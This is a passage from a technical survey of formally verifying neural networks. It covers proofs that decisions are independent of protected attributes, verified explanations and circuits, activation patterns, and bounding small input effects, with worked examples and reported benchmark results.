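A single counterexample can be unrepresentative of how a network treats real applicants. In the Adult Census piece mentioned above, the two people the network classified differently were both 89 years old and worked 59 hours a week. Decision independence over the whole input space fails whether the attribute changes the decision only for this pair or for half of all inputs. A more useful analysis would show where the attribute changes the decision and how often.

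### Finding the regions where the attribute matters

Urban and colleagues built such an analysis, in a tool called Libra, three years before Fairify. Libra starts from the idea of an unused input. An input is unused if, with the other inputs held fixed, every outcome that can occur with one of its values can also occur with every other value. A network gives only one outcome for each set of input values, so for a categorical attribute, being unused is the same as decision independence.

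For a continuous attribute such as age, the definition compares ranges of values. A network could satisfy the literal definition even if, within every range, it approved people of some ages and refused people of others. Libra's actual check is stricter because it requires that changing the age never change the outcome.

The simplest way to perform this check is a backward analysis, which starts from each outcome and works back through the layers to find the set of all inputs that lead to it. The analysis then drops the sensitive input from the description of each set. If the sets for two outcomes now overlap, people in the overlap can get either outcome, depending on the sensitive input.

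In the altered running example, y = x − 0.001 · ReLU(s), where *x* ranges from 0 to 1, *s* ranges from −1 to 1, and the decision is yes when *y* exceeds 0.5. The decision is therefore yes when *x* is greater than 0.5 + 0.001 · ReLU(s), and no otherwise. Some value of *s* gives a yes whenever *x* > 0.5, and some value gives a no whenever *x* ≤ 0.501. Both answers are possible for *x* above 0.5 and up to and including 0.501, so the decision depends on *s* in 0.1 per cent of the range of *x* and is independent of it everywhere else.

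This is too slow for larger networks because an exact backward analysis may have to consider every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Libra first runs a faster forward analysis, which divides the input space into pieces where most ReLUs are either always active or always inactive. Two settings control the effort. *U* is the largest number of undetermined ReLUs allowed in a piece, and *L* is the smallest size to which Libra may cut a piece.

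Urban and colleagues illustrate this with a credit network that has four hidden units and two inputs, the requested amount and the applicant's age, both scaled from 0 to 1. Age is the sensitive input, *U* is 2 and *L* is 0.25.

| Requested amount | Undetermined ReLUs | What Libra does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | cuts the piece in half |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | keeps it for the backward analysis |
| 0.5 to 1 | 4 | cuts the piece in half |
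| 0.5 to 0.75 | 2 | keeps it for the backward analysis |
| 0.75 to 1 | more than 2 | sets it aside, as it is too small to cut |

Libra never splits the range of ages, because a person and an otherwise identical person of a different age must stay in the same piece. If only one outcome is possible in a piece, changing the age cannot change the outcome, so the piece needs no backward analysis.

The two pieces that Libra keeps share two always-active units, so one backward analysis covers both. It proves that age makes no difference for amounts up to 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.75, it finds that age can change the decision for amounts from 0.54 upwards, which make up 21 per cent of the input space. The analysis does not cover amounts above 0.75, but a user can analyse them later with a larger *U* or a smaller *L*.

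To test Libra, Urban and colleagues planted a known dependence on age in the training data. They built one version of the German Credit dataset in which age made no difference by copying the records of one age group and changing only the age. In a second version, they randomly gave bad credit ratings to people aged 60 or over who asked for more than €1,000, until a fifth of the records had a counterpart with a different age and a different rating. They trained eight networks with 20 hidden units on each version.

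For loans above €1,000, Libra found that age could change the typical network's decision in about 7 per cent of the input space after training on the first version, and in 23 per cent after training on the second. These shares are slight overestimates, because Libra measures a box drawn around each region. With the fastest type of bounds, the typical analysis took 5 minutes for the first version and 16 for the second, though one took almost seven hours.

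The 7 per cent is perhaps the more surprising result, because the data behind it contained no dependence on age. A thousand records leave out most combinations of 17 inputs, and ordinary training doesn't force the network to ignore age on the combinations it hasn't seen. The network therefore still needs to be checked after the data has been cleaned.

Libra's main limitation is scale. Urban and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on Adult Census, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and gave Libra up to 13 hours on 12 processor cores. These are the best results for each size:

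| Hidden units | Share of input space analysed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 56 minutes |
| 12 | 99% | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| 20 | 89% | over 13 hours |
| 40 | 37% | 11 hours 32 minutes |
| 45 | 50% | 3 hours 23 minutes |

The size of the region matters more than the size of the network. For a network with 1,280 hidden units, Libra ran out of time on the whole input space. When the analysis was restricted to single, white, privately employed blue-collar workers aged up to 53, who make up 0.009 per cent of the input space, it covered 99.9 per cent of that region in about seven minutes. The result is a valid proof, but an easy one, because the forward analysis alone showed that each piece of the region allowed only one outcome, so no input, protected or not, could change the decision within a piece.

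### What share of inputs is provably fair?

Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, also cuts the input space into pieces, but it uses fast bounds throughout instead of an exact backward analysis. For an attribute with two values, it computes the range of possible scores in a piece twice, once for each value. It then compares both ranges with the decision threshold:

- If both ranges lie on the same side of the threshold, the attribute changes no decision in the piece, and FairQuant counts the piece as fair.
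- If the ranges lie on opposite sides, the attribute changes every decision in the piece, and FairQuant counts the piece as unfair.
- If either range includes the threshold, the piece is undecided, and FairQuant cuts it in half.

FairQuant chooses which attribute to cut by estimating how much each one can change the score. The estimate is a bound on the score's slope multiplied by the width of the attribute's range. FairQuant cuts each piece at most 20 times. After 15 cuts it also tests up to ten random people from the piece, and if the protected attribute changes the decision for any of them, it leaves the whole piece undecided.

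Kim and colleagues use the example of a hiring network with three inputs: an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and zero to five years of experience. This gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. A positive output means the applicant gets the job. At first, the output is bounded between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men. Both ranges include positive and negative values, so these bounds don't show whether gender can change the decision.

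FairQuant then separates interview scores of 4 and 5 from the rest. For these applicants the output is at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men, so all of them get the job, which proves that 12 of the 30 pairs are fair. Separating out a score of 3 proves six more pairs fair, bringing the total to 60 per cent. Running the network on all the pairs shows that 80 per cent are actually fair. The six unfair pairs all have an interview score of 1 or 2, and in each the woman gets the job and the man does not.

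The fair and unfair shares that FairQuant reports are lower bounds, and more cutting can only raise them. But if the other attributes are continuous, the fair share may never reach 100 per cent, even for a network that ignores the protected attribute. The original running example always outputs *x*. If the threshold is 0.3, some piece always contains *x* = 0.3, so both of its output ranges include the threshold. After 20 cuts, this piece covers about a millionth of the range of *x*. With more attributes, the boundary between yes and no runs through many pieces, and the undecided share shrinks more slowly. A product network avoids this problem because it requires both runs to have the same *x*.

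FairQuant handled all 32 networks within its 30-minute limit, on a machine with only two processors:

| Dataset and attribute | Networks | Hidden units | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 18–300 | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% | 0.4–71 s |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 9–124 | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% | 0.3–32 s |
| Adult Census, gender | 12 | 10–200 | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% | 0.9 s–8 min |
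| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24–10,000 | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% | 0.01–101 s |

The zeros in the "proved unfair" column mean only that FairQuant found no piece in which every pair was a counterexample. It found thousands of counterexamples in most of these networks, so the attribute did affect some decisions.

Fairify usually took about half an hour per network and proved much smaller shares, less than 1 per cent for every Adult Census network. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Fairify stops working on a piece once it finds a counterexample and was not designed to measure shares.

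The COMPAS results include complete answers for networks of up to 10,000 hidden units. But for all seven networks, the unfair share equals the number of counterexamples divided by 625, which suggests that the six inputs allow only 625 combinations of the unprotected attributes. If so, running each network 1,250 times would give the same answer. The Adult Census networks, with 13 inputs, are a better test, and there the proved share fell as low as 19 per cent for a network with 128 hidden units.

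These shares also give every combination of attribute values equal weight, so 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week count as much as any other group. FairQuant and Libra can both use a realistic distribution instead if someone supplies one.

### Checking the people in a dataset

Another way to give real people more weight is to check the records in a test set one by one. The fairness module of NNV, a MATLAB toolbox for neural network verification, does this. *FairNNV* (Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) defines the module's Verified Fairness score as the share of test records for which the tool proves that the class stays the same.

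The module makes two checks on each record. The first changes only the protected attribute. If that attribute has two values, the check takes only two runs of the network, so it is ordinary testing. The second check also lets the numerical attributes vary by a small amount, which gives infinitely many inputs and so requires a proof.

NNV represents these inputs as a star set, which contains every point that can be reached by adding multiples of several fixed vectors to a central point, where linear inequalities limit the multiples. Applying a layer's weights to a star set produces another star set, without approximation. When a ReLU's input can be positive or negative within the set, NNV splits the set in two. Finally, it checks whether every reachable output gives the original class.

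Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built the module into the latest version of the toolbox, described in *NNV3*. A Verified Fairness score describes a sample of people, while FairQuant's shares describe the input space, so the two are not comparable. The score is probably more informative about typical applicants, but it provides no guarantee for an applicant outside the sample.

### Training for independence

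None of these tools repairs a network that fails. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) instead start with a network whose decisions provably don't depend on the protected attribute and try to preserve that independence during training.

It is fairly easy to start with a network whose decisions provably don't depend on the protected attribute. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same class, but it can hardly learn, so Zhang and Sun used small random weights and checked the result with Fairify. Fairify certified the starting networks for all six datasets, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each. These networks had 124 hidden units and were 56 to 76 per cent accurate.

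During training, Zhang and Sun then randomise the protected attribute. If it has *k* possible values, each training example keeps its true value with probability

e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise gets one of the other values at random. They choose γ so that the updates to the weights that could carry the attribute's influence cancel out on average.

Zhang and Sun state that this guarantees fairness after training, but their central theorem establishes only that the updated network is "expected to be individually fair". The difference is visible in a very small network with output *wx* + *vs*, where the protected attribute *s* is 1 or −1 and *v* starts at zero, so the output does not initially depend on *s*. Each training step changes *v* by an amount that depends on the average of *s* over a batch of examples, weighted by how strongly each example pushes the output up or down. If *s* is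 random, this average is zero in expectation. But if all 64 examples in a batch push equally hard in the same direction, and 33 have *s* = 1 while 31 have *s* = −1, the average is not zero, so the step makes *v* nonzero. The decision then depends on *s* for applicants close enough to the threshold.

Zhang and Sun bound the probability of a large deviation, and larger samples make one less likely. But a small deviation is enough to break decision independence, so a verifier still has to check the trained networks. Zhang and Sun did not run one because they assumed the guarantee held.

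In nine tests on held-out records, changing the protected attribute changed none of the trained networks' decisions. With ordinary training, it changed between 3 and 74 per cent of decisions, and the highest figure was for gender in a dataset about law students. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, but by almost five points on COMPAS. Training took about 2 per cent longer than usual.

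The comparison leaves out a network trained without the protected attribute. Its output would be exactly independent of the attribute because the attribute would not be an input, so no verifier would be needed. Randomising the attribute is worthwhile only if it produces a better network than leaving the attribute out, which the experiments do not test.

### What if the network uses a postcode instead?

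The main objection to all of these proofs is that a network can ignore a protected attribute and still discriminate through inputs correlated with it. Urban and colleagues mention credit models that could use an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for race, or a first name for gender.

The original running example is an extreme case. Suppose *s* is the protected attribute and *x* is the type of neighbourhood an applicant lives in, each equally often 0 or 1. The output provably does not depend on *s*, but if *x* matches *s* for nine people in ten, so does the output. A lender that approves everyone with an output above 0.5 then approves 90 per cent of the people with *s* = 1 and 10 per cent of those with *s* = 0.

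The proof is still correct, but it only rules out the attribute affecting the decision through its own input. Whether that is enough depends on what the law or the lender's policy requires.

Urban and colleagues respond by treating the postcode as a sensitive input too. Libra works the same way whatever the reason an input is sensitive, so it can look for regions where the postcode changes the decision. In the example, it would find that *x* changes every decision. A lender can also check the two attributes separately. If changing the race never changes the decision for any postcode, and changing the postcode never changes it for any race, then changing both cannot change it either, because changing both is the same as changing one and then the other.

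Biswas and Rajan tried something similar with their relaxed queries. In one, they checked whether an Adult Census network gives the same class to people who differ in race and possibly also in marital status. Fairify refuted this kind of property for 21 of the 25 networks in one set of queries and 22 in another, and left the rest undecided. This was expected, since letting more inputs vary makes the requirement stricter and nearly all of these networks had failed the basic one.

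Income, occupation and education may all be correlated with race, and a network that had to ignore every correlated input might have nothing left to base a decision on. Someone has to judge which inputs are legitimate, because a verifier cannot. For example, Urban and colleagues used Libra to find that the number of previous offences affects the predicted risk of reoffending, an effect they regard as intended.

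Another approach, group fairness, measures outcomes directly. It requires that groups such as men and women get similar results overall, for example similar approval rates. The lender above fails this requirement, although its network meets the individual one.

Conversely, group fairness can miss discrimination that affects both groups equally. If a lender used the distance network, |x − s|, where *x* is a fair coin flip, and approved everyone with an output of 1, it would approve half of each group, but changing an applicant's protected attribute would always reverse the decision.

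Some training methods aim to weaken the statistical link between a network's predictions and the protected attribute. In adversarial debiasing, a second network is trained to predict the attribute from the first network's predictions, and training penalises the first network when the second succeeds. In principle this also discourages the use of stand-ins such as postcodes. But when Tumlin and colleagues applied it to Adult Census networks, the improvements in ordinary fairness tests did not match the changes in the Verified Fairness score, so a lender that wants both kinds of fairness has to check both.

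Group fairness is also harder to prove once and for all, because it depends on the population as well as the network. If people move house until *x* and *s* agree only half the time, the lender's approval rates become equal without any change to the network.

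## Which inputs and internal parts can be ignored for a given decision?

Nearly all the networks that researchers tested for fairness made some decisions that depended on the protected attribute. A single decision may still be independent of that attribute and of many other inputs. For a given decision, researchers in formal explainability search for a small set of inputs whose values guarantee the outcome, whatever values the other inputs take.

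### What counts as an explanation

Let *x* be a known input with *n* features, such as the pixels of an image, and let *S* be a set of some of those features. *S* is a formal explanation of the decision on *x*, within a region *R*, if

for every z in R that agrees with x on S:  N(z) and N(x) lead to the same decision.

The features in *S* are the allowed inputs, held at their known values, and the rest are excluded inputs. *S* is also called an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason. The set of all features is always an explanation, so the aim is to find a small one. Since *x* is known, an ordinary verifier can check a proposed explanation without a product network.

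*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) gives a medical example of why a proof matters. If an explanation lists only a patient's skin lesions as the grounds for a diagnosis, but patients with similar lesions and different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and may hide a bias in the model. A formal explanation that leaves out skin tone proves that changing this patient's skin tone to any other in *R* would not change the diagnosis.

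### Freeing one feature at a time

The usual algorithm starts with every feature fixed and goes through them in some order. For each feature, it uses a verifier to check whether the decision can change when that feature varies along with those already freed. It frees the feature if the decision cannot change and keeps it fixed otherwise.

Suppose a network computes y = 2p + q + r from three inputs between 0 and 1, and the decision is yes when *y* exceeds 1.5. For the input (1, 1, 1), *y* is 4 and the decision is yes. Trying *p* first gives:

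| Feature tried | Features free to vary | Smallest y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | p | 2 | p stays free |
| q | p, q | 1 | q is fixed |
| r | p, r | 1 | r is fixed |

The explanation is {q, r}. It is minimal: freeing either feature would allow the decision to change. One pass guarantees this, because a feature that fails the check when few others are free still fails once more are free. But if the algorithm tries *r*, then *q*, then *p*, the smallest values of *y* are 3, 2 and 0, and the explanation is {p}, which is also minimal but smaller.

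The algorithm has to check features together. Each of the three inputs can vary on its own without changing the decision, but if all three vary, *y* can fall to 0. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that it is therefore unsound to free several features after checking each one separately. For the same reason, the first explanation contains *q* even though *y* never falls below 3 when only *q* changes. Likewise, if gender appears in the explanation of a loan decision, changing the applicant's gender alone would not necessarily have changed the decision.

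An incomplete verifier can make explanations larger than necessary, but not wrong. In the running example, *x* = 2, *s* is between −1 and 1, and the decision is yes when the output exceeds 0.5. The output is always 2, so {x} is an explanation. But simple ranges for the hidden units only show that the output is between 0 and 4. A verifier that relied on these ranges could not rule out a no, so the algorithm would keep *s* in the explanation.

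### How hard is it to find the smallest explanation?

One way to find the smallest explanation is to look at sets of features that can change the decision when they vary together. In the example with three inputs, {p, q} and {p, r} are such sets, but {q, r} is not. Every explanation must contain at least one feature from each of these sets, since otherwise all the features in one set could vary and change the decision. The smallest set that meets this condition, called a minimum hitting set, is {p}, so {p} is the smallest explanation.

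This method becomes too slow for large networks, and complexity theory suggests that no method can avoid the difficulty entirely. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied networks whose inputs are 0 or 1. They compared explanations of one decision with global explanations, which are sets of features that fix the decision for every input. A global explanation is the same thing as decision independence from all the other features. Their results for ReLU networks are:

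| Question | For one known input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features fix the decision? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Do some *k* features or fewer fix it? | complete for the second level | co-NP-complete |
| Is this feature in no minimal explanation? | complete for the second level | co-NP-complete |
| Is this feature in every explanation? | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |

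The second and third rows may be surprising, because the questions are easier to answer for all inputs at once than for one. This follows from the step-by-step argument given earlier for race and postcode. If several features can never change a decision individually, they can't change one together either, so all these globally redundant features can be dropped at once. The remaining features form the only minimal global explanation. The greedy algorithm finds it with one verifier query per feature, regardless of the order in which it checks them.

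For a single decision this argument fails, because after the first change we are no longer at the known input. In the example, changing *q* is harmless at (1, 1, 1), but not after *p* has fallen to 0. Different orders can therefore lead to different minimal explanations, and Bassan and colleagues show that the number of minimal explanations can grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ/√n. The last row holds for a simpler reason. With inputs of 0 or 1, a feature is in every explanation of a decision exactly when flipping that feature alone flips the decision, and two runs are enough to check this.

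For a single weighted sum with a threshold, the order of difficulty is reversed. The smallest explanation of one decision is easy to find, because letting a feature vary can lower the sum by at most a fixed amount. In the example, letting *p* vary can lower *y* by 2, and *q* and *r* by 1 each, while the total reduction must stay below 2.5. Freeing the features with the smallest reductions first, for as long as the total stays below that limit, leaves the smallest explanation. Globally redundant features are harder to find. Suppose we add a fourth input *t* with weight 0.3 and let every input be 0 or 1. The other three terms always add up to a whole number, so adding 0.3 can never lift the sum past 1.5, and *t* is redundant. With many arbitrary weights, we would have to check whether any combination of them lands just short of the threshold, which is a version of subset sum, a well-known hard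 problem.

### Explanations for images

VeriX, a tool by Wu and colleagues, applies the greedy algorithm to image classifiers and lets each free pixel change by at most a stated amount. It measures how much altering each pixel alone changes the network's confidence, then frees the pixels with the smallest effect first. This resembles starting with the features that least affect a weighted sum, but in a deep network it is only a heuristic.

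Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They compared it with Anchors, a method that judges explanations by sampling instead of proof. Pixels could change by 5 per cent for MNIST and 0.5 per cent for GTSRB. The averages were:

| Method | MNIST: pixels kept | MNIST: time | GTSRB: pixels kept | GTSRB: time |
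|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, least sensitive first | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294 | 157 s | 384 | 814 s |
| VeriX, least sensitive first, incomplete verifier | 331 | 106 s | 385 | 858 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |

When Wu and colleagues overlapped each Anchors explanation with 1,000 other images, the predicted class stayed the same throughout for only 37 of 100 MNIST explanations and 15 of 100 GTSRB explanations. This test was harsher than VeriX's guarantee, which covers changes of up to 5 per cent, because the changes here could be much larger.

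The explanations often included black pixels in the background of a digit. A network that recognises a "2" may also rely on certain places not being white, since white there could make the digit a "0" or a "3". The verifier provides evidence for this without extra computation, because whenever it does not free a pixel, it has found an altered image that the network classifies differently.

In this setting, an input is irrelevant only up to a certain amount of change. For one image of a "0", every pixel could vary by 1 per cent without affecting the decision, so the smallest explanation contained no pixels. When larger changes were allowed, fewer pixels could be ignored.

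An explanation takes hundreds of queries, so later work has tried to reduce the computation each query needs. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) first replaces the network with a smaller one by merging neurons that behave similarly. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range instead of a number, and this range always contains the original network's output. Any set of features that fixes the decision in the smaller network therefore also fixes it in the original.

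If the check fails, the method runs the counterexample through the original network. If the decision changes there too, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, so the method splits some neurons apart again and repeats the check. In one of the paper's small examples, fixing the third of three inputs is enough to explain the decision. With all three hidden neurons merged, the two classes' output ranges were 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, which overlap, so the check failed. With only two neurons merged, the ranges were 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the check succeeded.

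This reduced the time per image by 41 per cent for MNIST, 36 per cent for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent for GTSRB, though GTSRB images still took almost three hours each on average. The gain was clearer under a 100-second time limit, when the average MNIST explanation had 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method. Bassan and colleagues also checked explanations from two sampling methods, Anchors and SIS. Anchors' explanations fixed the decision in 25 per cent of cases for MNIST, 3 per cent for CIFAR-10 and 17 per cent for GTSRB. Those from SIS did so in 22, 0 and 6 per cent of cases, respectively.

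Freeing features in groups also saves time. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX from *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tries to free a whole group with one query and splits the group in half if the query fails. Boumazouza and colleagues compute linear bounds on how much the chosen class's lead over each other class can shrink. These bounds give every feature a fixed worst-case effect, as in a weighted sum, so the method can safely free any group whose total effect is small enough. It produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10.

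Queries can run out of time on the largest networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a network with 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the standard method took about four hours per MNIST image and kept 452 of the 784 pixels. It found no counterexamples, so it kept those pixels only because the verifier could not decide within the limit whether they could be ignored.

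De Palma and colleagues therefore put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The search took 74 minutes per image and found counterexamples for 207 pixels, leaving 249 undecided. However, a counterexample may also rely on changes to undecided pixels, so it is weaker evidence that the pixel in question matters.

### When can a neuron be removed?

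The same questions apply to a network's internal parts. Removing a neuron means replacing its output with zero. This is safe if the network's output stays the same for every input in the region.

In the running example, let *x* and *s* both range from 0 to 1. The simplification that Fairify uses then removes h₂ and h₄, which are always zero, and drops the ReLUs of the other two neurons. What remains is

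y = (x + s) − s = x.

Once we combine the weights, *s* has no connection to the output, so dependency analysis can prove exact independence on this region, which it could not do for the original network. The proof does not cover negative values of *s*, for which h₄ is needed.

Simple bounds were enough here, but in general it is hard to decide whether a neuron can be removed. In the network built from a logical formula, the last ReLU outputs zero for every input, and so can be removed safely, exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A method that always identified removable neurons would therefore also decide unsatisfiability. Removing a neuron sets known weights to zero, so it avoids the harder problem of uncertain weights.

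Neurons can also be removable only as a group. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example

v₁ = ReLU(x),  v₂ = ReLU(x),  v₃ = x,  y = v₁ − v₂ + v₃,

where *x* ranges from 0 to 1. The output is *x*. Removing any one of the three units changes it, to 0 without v₃, to 2*x* without v₂ and to 0 without v₁. Removing v₁ and v₂ together leaves it unchanged. A greedy algorithm that tries one unit at a time removes nothing.

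### Circuits with a proof

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a network computes its answers, often by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that accounts for its behaviour on some task. To test a circuit, they patch all the other components, replacing their activations with chosen values such as zeros or averages, and compare the result with the full network's output. These tests normally use a limited number of inputs, so they don't show whether the circuit also works on inputs between the tested ones.

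Hadad and colleagues published a way to prove it in February 2026. They define two guarantees, each with a tolerance δ:

- **Over a region of inputs.** The other components hold fixed values, for instance zero. For every input in the region, the circuit's output must be within δ of the full network's.
- **Over the values of the other components.** The circuit receives a known input *x*, and the other components hold whatever activations they would have on some other input *z*. For every *z* in a region, the output must be within δ of the full network's output on *x*.

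The second guarantee is tolerance independence applied to activations instead of excluded inputs. It covers only combinations of activations that some real input in the region produces.

To check the first guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input, much like a product network. The verifier must then prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ. For the second guarantee, the full network receives *z* and the copy receives *x*. Extra connections carry the activations of the components outside the circuit from the full network into the copy. Checking both guarantees at once requires a joined network with three parts.

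The search for a small circuit works like the search for a small explanation. It starts with the whole network and tries removing each component in turn, leaving it out if the verifier can prove that the guarantee still holds. Unlike an explanation, which always stays valid when more features are fixed, a circuit can stop working when components are added. In the example above, v₃ alone is a perfect circuit when the others are zero, but v₁ and v₃ together output 2*x*. The greedy search can therefore stop too early.

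Repeating passes until nothing more can be removed guarantees only that no single component is removable. Hadad and colleagues proved that one pass also rules out removable groups if the guarantee is monotonic, meaning that adding components never breaks it. They showed that it is monotonic if the circuit satisfies both guarantees, the region for *z* includes the region for the circuit's own inputs, and any combination of some components' activations from one run with the rest from another can be produced by a single run.

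That last requirement is very strict. The small example fails it because v₁ and v₂ are always equal. Any network with several layers of components also fails it, because the earlier activations determine the later ones, unless the later ones never change. All the networks in the experiments have several layers of components, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, and their circuits may still contain groups of components that could be removed.

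Hadad and colleagues checked how close their circuits were to the smallest possible size on 50 MNIST images. They collected groups of up to three neurons whose removal broke the guarantee, then computed the smallest set containing at least one neuron from each group (a minimum hitting set). If the guarantee is monotonic, no valid circuit can be smaller than this set. None of the circuits they found was smaller, and some were that size.

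### How well do circuits found by sampling hold up?

Hadad and colleagues compared circuits found by proof with circuits found by testing only the sampled images. Each circuit had to account for three images of the same class (or three low-error images, in the aircraft task described below) together with all images very close to them. They used the verifier α,β-CROWN to check whether the sampled circuits also satisfied the first guarantee:

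| Dataset | Components in network | Sampled: size | Sampled: held over region | Sampled: time | Proved: size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

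TaxiNet is a dataset of runway images for estimating an aircraft's position. A filter is a group of neurons that detects the same pattern everywhere in an image. The proved circuits held over the region in 100 per cent of cases, which was guaranteed because the search accepts only removals that the verifier has proved safe. The small number of extra components this took, between one and three on average, is more informative.

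A proved CIFAR-10 circuit took about 13,000 times as long to find as a sampled one. That is about 41 seconds for each of the 72 filters, close to the 45-second limit on branch and bound in each query. Some filters may therefore have stayed in the circuit only because the verifier ran out of time.

For the second guarantee, the researchers compared proved circuits with circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their average:

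| Dataset | Zeros: size | Zeros: held | Averages: size | Averages: held | Proved: size | Proved: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

These percentages exclude cases in which the verifier timed out, which made up 31 per cent of the CIFAR-10 cases and 12 per cent of the MNIST cases. On MNIST the proved circuits were smaller than the others, probably because zero or an overall average can be further from a neuron's normal activation on a given image than any activation a similar image would produce. On CIFAR-10, with a very tight tolerance of 0.1, only about six of the 72 filters could be ignored.

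For the image classifiers, both tables concern only the score of the correct class. In the first MNIST test, for example, this score could move by up to 2. That does not guarantee the same decision, because another class's score might rise. Hadad and colleagues also ran an MNIST test that required the winning class to keep half its original lead over the runner-up. In that test, proved circuits averaged 12.0 neurons, while sampled circuits averaged 5.2 and held in 73 per cent of cases.

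### Small networks and small regions

The MNIST network in these experiments has 31 neurons and about 10,000 parameters, and the TaxiNet network has only eight filters to choose from. The greedy search needs at least one query per component, and each query gets harder as the network grows. The experiments therefore do not show whether the method would work on networks of the size people normally use. Grouping neurons into larger components would reduce the number of queries but make the circuits less detailed.

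The regions are small too, and enlarging them left hardly anything that could be ignored. On MNIST, each pixel could change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, none of the sampled circuits held, and the proved circuits grew to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. On TaxiNet, doubling the permitted change from 0.005 to 0.01 increased the proved circuits from 6.8 to 7.9 of the eight filters.

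A proved circuit therefore accounts for three images and the inputs close to them. It is still unknown whether a single small circuit could account for a whole class, such as every handwritten "7". A circuit needs more components to match the full network across a wider region, and it might need nearly all of the network's components to match it across a whole class.

### Patterns of active neurons

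*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) defines regions by patterns of neuron activity inside the network, rather than as small boxes around known inputs. A pattern requires some neurons to be on, meaning their output is positive, and some to be off, and it may leave others unspecified. If every input that produces the pattern leads to the same decision, then for those inputs the decision does not depend on anything the pattern leaves out.

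Their example has two inputs and two hidden layers. The first layer computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and the second computes

c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b),  d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b).

The two classes have scores *c* − *d* and *d* − *c*. When *a* is on and *b* is off, *c* is 0.5*a*, which is positive, and *d* is zero, so the first class has the higher score regardless of the exact value of *a*. This pattern covers all inputs with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, including (1, −1) and (1, −1000).

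A pattern is minimal if dropping any neuron from it would make the claim false. Gopinath and colleagues looked for patterns either by refining them step by step with the verifier Reluplex or by training decision trees on recorded activations, which produced rules that a verifier could then check.

Choosing which neurons to include in a pattern involves a trade-off between ease of proof and the number of inputs covered. If a pattern fixes the state of every neuron, the network is linear on the region the pattern defines, and the claim is easy to prove, but the region may contain only one known input and a few close neighbours. A pattern in a single later layer can cover many more inputs, including ones that look quite different but that the network processes similarly. Its region in the input space may then consist of many separate pieces, which makes the proof harder.

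Gopinath and colleagues also had the program skip the remaining layers and return a pattern's class as soon as an input produced that pattern, if the pattern was a common one. This is safe if a verifier has proved that the pattern always leads to that class, but a pattern tested only on data can give the wrong class for a new input.

According to Hadad and colleagues, Geng and colleagues proposed in 2023 to use activation patterns as specifications, verifying networks on all inputs that share a pattern instead of on small neighbourhoods. In 2024, Geng and colleagues worked on finding minimal patterns by dropping neurons whose state did not matter. A pattern identifies inputs for which the decision is already settled, but unlike a circuit, it does not compute anything. The network still has to run up to the last neuron in the pattern to determine whether an input matches.

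## How tightly can an input's effect be bounded when it is not zero?

Wurm argues that exact independence is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the excluded input correlates with anything in the training data, training will give it some influence on the output. The influence is usually too small to matter, but the network still fails a test for exact independence.

Each training step changes a weight in the direction that reduces the average error on the data. For the weights that carry *s*, this change is zero only if *s* is uncorrelated with the remaining errors, and a finite dataset nearly always has some correlation, if only by chance. Training also starts from random weights, and nothing pushes their combined effect to exactly zero.

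Suppose training leaves the running example with a weight of −0.99 on h₃ instead of −1. The network then computes

y = x + 0.01 · ReLU(s).

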